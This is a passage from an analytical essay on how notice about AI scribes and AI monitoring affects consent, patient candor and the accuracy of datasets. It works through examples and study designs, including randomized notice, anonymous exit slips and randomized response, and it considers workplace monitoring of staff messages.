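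The AI Act requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, even if the analysis happens afterwards on a recording. They don't have to say why they use it. The Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires organizations that use them in decisions about applicants to tell the applicants. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists employment among the fields affected by the delay. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some applicants may get no notice under this rule even after 2027.

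When the duty applies, employers will have to tell applicants that they are subject to an AI system. Employers who say only that will be giving roughly the notice that led to more fabrication in Lakhiwal and colleagues' experiments. A European employer who wants honest answers has a practical reason to explain the criteria too.

### The cost of fuller notice

When clinics and companies explain more about the AI they use, fewer people agree to it, and those who do may be more careful. But with less explanation, people consent to something they don't understand.

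A defender of short notice could argue that a detailed explanation may discourage patients from telling doctors what they need to know. If the doctor describes the vendor's storage terms, a patient with a drug problem may worry about a leak and not mention the drug use, even though it would have changed the treatment. Any one recording is unlikely to leak, while a missed drug interaction could kill. Explaining the scribe also takes time from a short visit, and some patients at the English fracture clinic preferred not to hear about it at all. On this view, doctors should mention the scribe briefly, answer questions honestly and leave data protection to the law.

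A defender of fuller notice can point to the same patient. He has the most to lose if a court or a thief obtains the recording, so a doctor who gives him a short notice gets his candor by hiding the facts that matter most to him. He may also find out later. Quinn noticed a propped-up iPad, and Saucedo says he found out from his notes. A patient who learns afterwards that he spoke under a false impression may never be candid with that doctor again, and a study of a single visit would not detect this.

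The case for fuller notice is stronger, because clinics can change the facts that put people off. Many patients in the New York survey, for instance, did not want the vendor to have their data. If the vendor deletes the audio within days and may not use it for anything else, the clinic can give a reasonably complete notice in two sentences. That notice will still put off some patients, since a court can order the clinic to hand over the note. But if the full notice seems too alarming to read aloud, the clinic should probably renegotiate its contract with the vendor before shortening the notice.

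Fuller notice is also less certain to reduce candor than to reduce agreement, because the New York experiment measured only agreement. Patients who know exactly where a recording goes might speak more freely than those who imagine the worst. A clinic could test this by having patients fill in a confidential questionnaire about drinking or drugs, giving them the short or the long notice at random, and then comparing how many in each group raise the subject with the doctor.

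## What withholding does to records, datasets and AI oversight

Few clinics will run that test, but many will have thousands of transcripts and may use them to estimate, for example, how many of their patients drink heavily. The estimate will be too low if heavy drinkers are more likely than others to refuse recording, or if some agree to it but don't mention their drinking.

### A worked example

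In this hypothetical example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 drink heavily, so the true rate is 20 percent. The clinic asks every patient for permission to record the visit with an AI scribe. Fifty-five percent of the heavy drinkers agree, compared with 80 percent of the other 800 patients. Of the heavy drinkers who agree, 35 percent don't mention their drinking.

| | Known heavy drinkers | Patients in the count | Rate |
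|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| After refusals | 55% of 200 = 110 | 110 + 80% of 800 = 750 | 14.7% |
| After silence | 65% of 110 = 71.5 | 750 | 9.5% |

Refusal removes 90 heavy drinkers and silence hides only 38.5, yet each lowers the rate by about five percentage points. The 90 drop out of the count, along with the 160 other patients who refuse. Heavy drinkers who keep silent are still counted, but as people without a drinking problem, so each of them lowers the rate more than one who refuses.

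The 35 percent comes from the New York patients who expected to censor themselves about mental health, and it may well be too high. Suppose instead that a third of heavy drinkers refuse recording, the same share as among patients with anxiety or depression in Martin and Martin's practice. If a tenth of other patients also refuse, and a tenth of the heavy drinkers who agree don't mention their drinking, the recorded rate is about 14 percent, which is closer to the true rate but still nearly a third below it.

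### How a fall can look like an improvement

Suppose the health authority that funds the clinic found a 20 percent rate of heavy drinking in a confidential survey last year. This year it has an AI count heavy drinkers in the transcripts and gets 9.5 percent. If the clinic opened an alcohol program in the meantime, the program will seem to have cut heavy drinking by about half, even though nobody is drinking less, and the authority may decide that the clinic needs fewer counselors. The authority wouldn't notice the problem from the overall consent rate, because 75 percent looks respectable.

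The transcripts also can't show which problem caused the fall. The recorded rate would be the same 9.5 percent if heavy drinkers agreed to recording as often as everyone else and 52 percent of them kept silent, or if only 34 percent agreed and all of them spoke openly. A patient who refuses recording may still tell the doctor about the drinking, which makes only the dataset less accurate, but one who keeps silent may get a prescription that is dangerous with alcohol.

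Even if the authority could be sure that nobody had kept silent, the 250 refusals would leave the true rate anywhere from about 7 percent, if none of those patients drank heavily, to 32 percent, if all of them did.

Real records are harder to interpret because an AI scribe changes the notes as well as the conversation. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups in eastern Massachusetts. A language model rated the psychiatric symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10. Notes drafted by AI scribes scored higher than unscribed notes from the same period on all six scales, such as 2.05 versus 1.57 on the scale for feelings like fear and loss. But doctors entered a depression diagnosis code in 9 percent of the visits with an AI scribe, compared with 12 percent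 of the unscribed ones.

Patients' scores on a standard depression questionnaire were almost identical in the two groups, so depression and its symptoms were probably about equally common in both. Yet an official who counted diagnosis codes might conclude that depression had fallen by a quarter, while one who had an AI read the notes might conclude that symptoms had become more common.

The higher symptom scores are some evidence against the fear that patients tell doctors less when an AI scribe is used. But the AI-drafted notes were also about 70 percent longer, so they could include symptoms that a busy doctor would hear but not write down. Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software writes the note, which could explain the missing diagnoses.

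Differences between patients who consented to AI scribing and those who refused may also have contributed. The researchers identified AI-scribed visits by the consent recorded in the note, so patients who refused could have ended up in the comparison group. In the AI group, 17 percent of patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20 percent in the unscribed group. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because patients in the AI group were still less likely to get a diagnosis, an antidepressant or a referral after the researchers adjusted for earlier depression.

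### Who is missing from a dataset

When people can refuse to join a dataset, it overrepresents the kinds of people who are more likely to agree. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that asked people whether researchers could reuse their health records. Where people had to opt in, 84 percent agreed, and those who did were more likely to be male, educated and well off. In the only study that tried both procedures, 21 percent agreed when they had to opt in, and 95.6 percent stayed in when they were included by default.

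An opt-out rule could make the count of heavy drinkers less accurate, even if it keeps every patient in the dataset. Suppose the clinic records all 1,000 patients by default, and the 90 heavy drinkers who would have refused stay in but don't mention alcohol. The transcripts then show 71.5 heavy drinkers among 1,000 patients, or about 7 percent, which is further from the true rate than the earlier estimate.

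Some collections report how many eligible people are missing from them. *The ‘One in a Million’ study* created an archive of videotaped visits to family doctors in the west of England. Of 421 eligible patients, 334 agreed to take part, and 300 of those allowed other researchers to use the material. Outside researchers can therefore see at most 71 percent of the eligible patients.

In *Refusal of videorecording*, Howe (1997) could compare patients who refused filming with those who agreed because a research assistant gave patients a short questionnaire in the waiting room before asking for permission to film. Patients who openly presented a psychological problem were more likely to refuse, as were younger patients. Distress, whether measured by the questionnaire or judged by the doctor, mattered less. Perhaps a distressed patient who has come about a sore knee has little reason to mind being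 filmed. If so, a collection of recordings may include many depressed patients but lack conversations about depression.

Visits can also be missing even though no patient refused to be recorded. In the depression trial that Henry and colleagues reused, 36 of 135 clinicians declined recording, so the researchers never asked their patients. Clinicians in academic practices were much more likely to agree, so such recordings overrepresent places where doctors are used to being studied. Family doctors in Toronto also left the scribe off in some sensitive appointments. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors used a scribe in 18.2 percent of 10,344 encounters, and the patients in those encounters were younger than the rest.

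People who agree may also change what they contribute once they know what it will be used for, as players did when told that their choices would train an AI.

### What 1,573 therapy sessions can show

A recent study shows which questions a selected dataset can still answer. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to score therapy transcripts from Alexander Street, a collection licensed for academic use. The models rated how much empathy the therapist showed in each turn, how far the therapist explored what the client had said, and how personal the client's next turn was (self-disclosure). On a test sample, the self-disclosure scores agreed well with those of trained students.

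Clients gave slightly more personal answers when the therapist had just shown empathy or asked an exploratory question. The standardized association was 0.086 in both cases, so each behavior accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in self-disclosure. How warm the relationship had seemed in the previous session made no detectable difference.

The analysis covers 119,233 client turns from 1,573 sessions, but only 37 clients. They averaged more than 40 sessions each, so they are mostly people who accepted recording and stayed in therapy for a long time. The data exclude clients who refused recording, and adding more sessions with the same 37 people would not provide information about those who refused.

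Withholding distorts this analysis less than it would a comparison between clients, because Chen and colleagues measured each client against that client's own average. If a man never mentions his drinking, the omission lowers all his scores in much the same way, so it largely drops out of the comparison. The data can therefore show whether he opens up more after an empathic remark, but not how much he is hiding or whether he is more candid than another client. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't be used to study differences between clients. They also couldn't compare types of client, because the 37 people had 118 recorded conditions, which left only one or two clients for each.

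Withholding that varies from moment to moment is a bigger problem. A client might become careful only when the therapist's questions come close to his drinking, and tell a sad story about his father instead. The model would probably score the story as high self-disclosure and the question as a success. A human coder working from the transcript could make the same mistake.

The study also provides a weak test of habituation. If the recorder had made clients guarded and they had slowly got used to it, their self-disclosure should have risen over the sessions, but it didn't rise detectably. However, the researchers had to leave out each client's first session, when any caution was probably greatest. If clients do adjust within two sessions, as some say, these data might show little of the change.

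### How little research measures what goes unsaid

In September 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh published *Beyond productivity*, a review of the risks of AI scribes. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Research had concentrated on accuracy, documentation burden and time saved, with far less on how scribes affect what patients reveal.

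The imbalance is partly practical. No system logs what a patient decided not to say, but medical record systems do log how long a doctor spends typing, so a researcher can measure time saved for thousands of doctors without talking to anyone.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* lists drug use, domestic abuse and mental health among the subjects that patients may hesitate to raise when an AI is processing the conversation. The concern is reasonable, but the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces. They also didn't search preprints or follow up citations, so they may have missed relevant studies.

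The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), a summary for clinicians, begins its advice with "An AI scribe changes what patients tell you" but mentions the thin evidence further down. A clinician who reads only the first line would think researchers had measured the change. The summary's recommendation to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics is sensible even if the effect turns out to be small, since making the offer takes little effort.

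### Separating refusal from withholding

To separate the two, researchers need information about patients beyond the recordings those patients agreed to. Secretly recording the people who refuse would provide it, but ethical objections ended such experiments in counseling. Four other designs are more acceptable.

**Randomizing the notice.** A clinic can give patients a short or a full notice at random and compare how many agree, which shows how the full notice affects refusal. But comparing the answers of those who agree could mislead, because the full notice may have driven away the patients with the most to hide. To measure withholding, the clinic can give everyone the full notice first. Doctors then choose a random half of those who agree and, just before asking about alcohol, remind them who may read the transcript. All these patients accepted the same terms, so any difference in their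 answers comes from withholding.

The main difficulty is the number of patients the study would need. If 60 percent of heavy drinkers mention their drinking without the reminder and 50 percent with it, researchers would need about 385 heavy drinkers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a fifth of patients drink heavily and 55 percent of those agree to recording, the clinic would have to approach about 7,000 patients.

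The reminder raises an ethical problem because it may lead some patients to hide something their doctor needs to know. The clinic could reduce this harm by having the doctor ask again with the recording off. It would be wrong to solve the problem by giving either group too little information to decide whether to agree.

A study could switch the recording off for part of each visit. If patients raise new subjects once the recording stops, they were probably withholding them before. Harper and Hudson ran a similar experiment in marriage counseling, but they kept recording after saying they had stopped. Here the recording would really stop, leaving no transcript of that part, so the doctor would have to note on a checklist which subjects came up in each part. Half of the patients should have the unrecorded part first, since people often leave awkward subjects until the end anyway.

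Patients who have just been recorded may stay cautious after the recording stops. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study in Tanzania, compared health workers' records on days with and without interviews of departing patients. According to the study, staff who knew about the wider trial may similarly have been more careful on days without interviews, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

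This design adds a few minutes to each visit and requires doctors who can still take their own notes. It is the most useful design for patients because they get some private time with the doctor, provided the recording really stops. In one hospital project described by Karlsen and colleagues, researchers turned or covered the camera during physical examinations, but it still picked up some of the dialogue.

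The clinic gives each departing patient an anonymous slip asking whether they drink heavily and whether they agreed to recording. In the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 slips would report heavy drinking, and 110 of those would come from patients who had agreed. The other 90 heavy drinkers are missing from the transcripts because they refused recording. Of the 110 who agreed, only 71 or 72 mention drinking in the transcripts, so the remaining 38 or 39 withheld it. The clinic compares only totals, so nobody has to match a slip to a transcript.

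This is cheap, but it works only if patients fill in the slips and tell the truth. Some people underreport their drinking even anonymously, so the method would tend to underestimate both gaps. Patients may also be more guarded at the clinic than at home, as Martin and Martin's filmed patients seemed to be, and mailed questionnaires often don't come back. The ethical problem is that nobody can help a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on an anonymous slip. A clinic could leave that question out, or at least print a crisis line next to it.

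**Indirect questioning.** Some people won't admit to a problem even anonymously, so researchers can use a method that keeps any one person's answer from revealing the truth. Stanley Warner proposed a method of this kind in 1965. In one later version, a clinic asks patients whether they drink heavily, and each patient tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes doesn't prove that a patient drinks heavily. If 200 of 1,000 patients drink heavily, about 500 say yes because of the coin, and about 100 of the other 500 say yes because it is true. The clinic subtracts 500 from the 600 yeses, then doubles the remaining 100 because only about half the patients had to answer truthfully. This gives an estimate of 200 heavy drinkers.

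The coin protects each patient but makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 patients answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would usually fall within 2.5 points of the true 20 percent. With the coin it falls within about 6 points, and the clinic would need six times as many patients to match that precision. Among the 750 who agreed to recording, the method would give about 14.7 percent, plus or minus 7, a margin too wide to distinguish it from the 9.5 percent in the transcripts. The method therefore suits a large health system better than a single clinic.

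Indirect questioning protects privacy better than the other designs, but it asks people who hardly drink to say that they drink heavily. Some will refuse or misunderstand the instructions, which will make the estimate too low.

### When an AI reads transcripts to supervise people

Health systems and employers that already have transcripts can use AI to check all of them, whereas a human supervisor could sample only a few. Chen and colleagues hope their measures will eventually help train and supervise therapists. They say the measures are currently suitable for research but not for clinical guidance, because nobody has tested them against expert judgment or patients' outcomes.

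An AI that reads transcripts misses some of the signs that a person is holding back. According to Medical Economics, a scribe's transcript omits silences, which can signal discomfort, and speech software often drops sounds such as "um" and "hmm." In one study that Karlsen and colleagues describe, 13 patients with advanced cancer tended to raise their fears indirectly. They hesitated, frowned or looked away as they did so, but not when giving neutral information.

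The AI can also misinterpret the information it does receive. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may mistake the emotional restraint that is normal in some cultures for disengagement. A therapist with many reserved clients might then get a poor rating despite doing the job well.

If the AI reads notes instead of transcripts, a topic may be missing because the software that drafted the notes left it out. In an evaluation reported by Medical Economics, physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the AI-drafted notes they reviewed. Doctors are supposed to catch these omissions before signing, but Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that anyone who has read 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth attentively.

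People under supervision can change their behavior too. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, describes a study in which observers sat in on some visits and trained actors posed as patients in others. Care scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher with the observers, though the gap ranged from slightly negative to 61 points. A supervisor who had only the observers' reports would have considerably overestimated the quality of care.

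A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct when people know that an AI is reading their messages. Suppose that 5 of a company's 100 managers bully their staff, and that an AI reads the company's messages and never accuses an innocent manager. If nobody knows about the AI, it might find evidence against four of the five bullies, leaving one among the 96 managers with clean records, or about 1 percent. If everyone has been told about the AI, most of the bullies might switch to phone calls, and it might find evidence against only one, leaving four among the 99 managers with clean records. A clean record would then lower the chance that a manager is a bully only from 5 percent to about 4 percent.

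Evidence of wrongdoing keeps its value in this example. A threatening message is just as damning when its author knew an AI might read it, but the absence of such messages is less informative than their presence.

A defender of monitoring could reply that notice would make some bullies stop rather than hide, and that preventing bullying is worth more than detecting it. There is evidence that people behave better when observed. In another study in the review, the quality of care that patients reported when interviewed on leaving a clinic rose by 13 percentage points after a research team arrived to observe. Staff in the German intensive care unit that Rahe and colleagues studied also cleaned their hands more often while the student with the checklist was there.

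Those improvements may last only while the observer is present, as in the German unit, but an AI that reads every transcript is always present, which is a good argument for monitoring. However, the studies concern ordinary lapses in care, which staff can easily correct, and one other study in the review found that observation had a negligible effect. Monitoring may affect deliberate misconduct differently, because someone who wants to exploit a client has a reason to do it where nobody is recording. In the workplace studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, monitored workers also showed slightly more counterproductive behavior, although those correlations can't establish that monitoring caused it.

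A company can't tell from clean transcripts whether bullying has stopped or moved. A confidential reporting channel that the AI doesn't read and managers can't trace can help it find out. If bullying has stopped, complaints through that channel should fall. If complaints don't fall while messages become cleaner, the bullying has probably moved to phone calls. Many victims never file a report, and some reports are false or mistaken. But a company that closes its reporting channel because an AI now reads staff messages would lose its best check on what the AI can't see.
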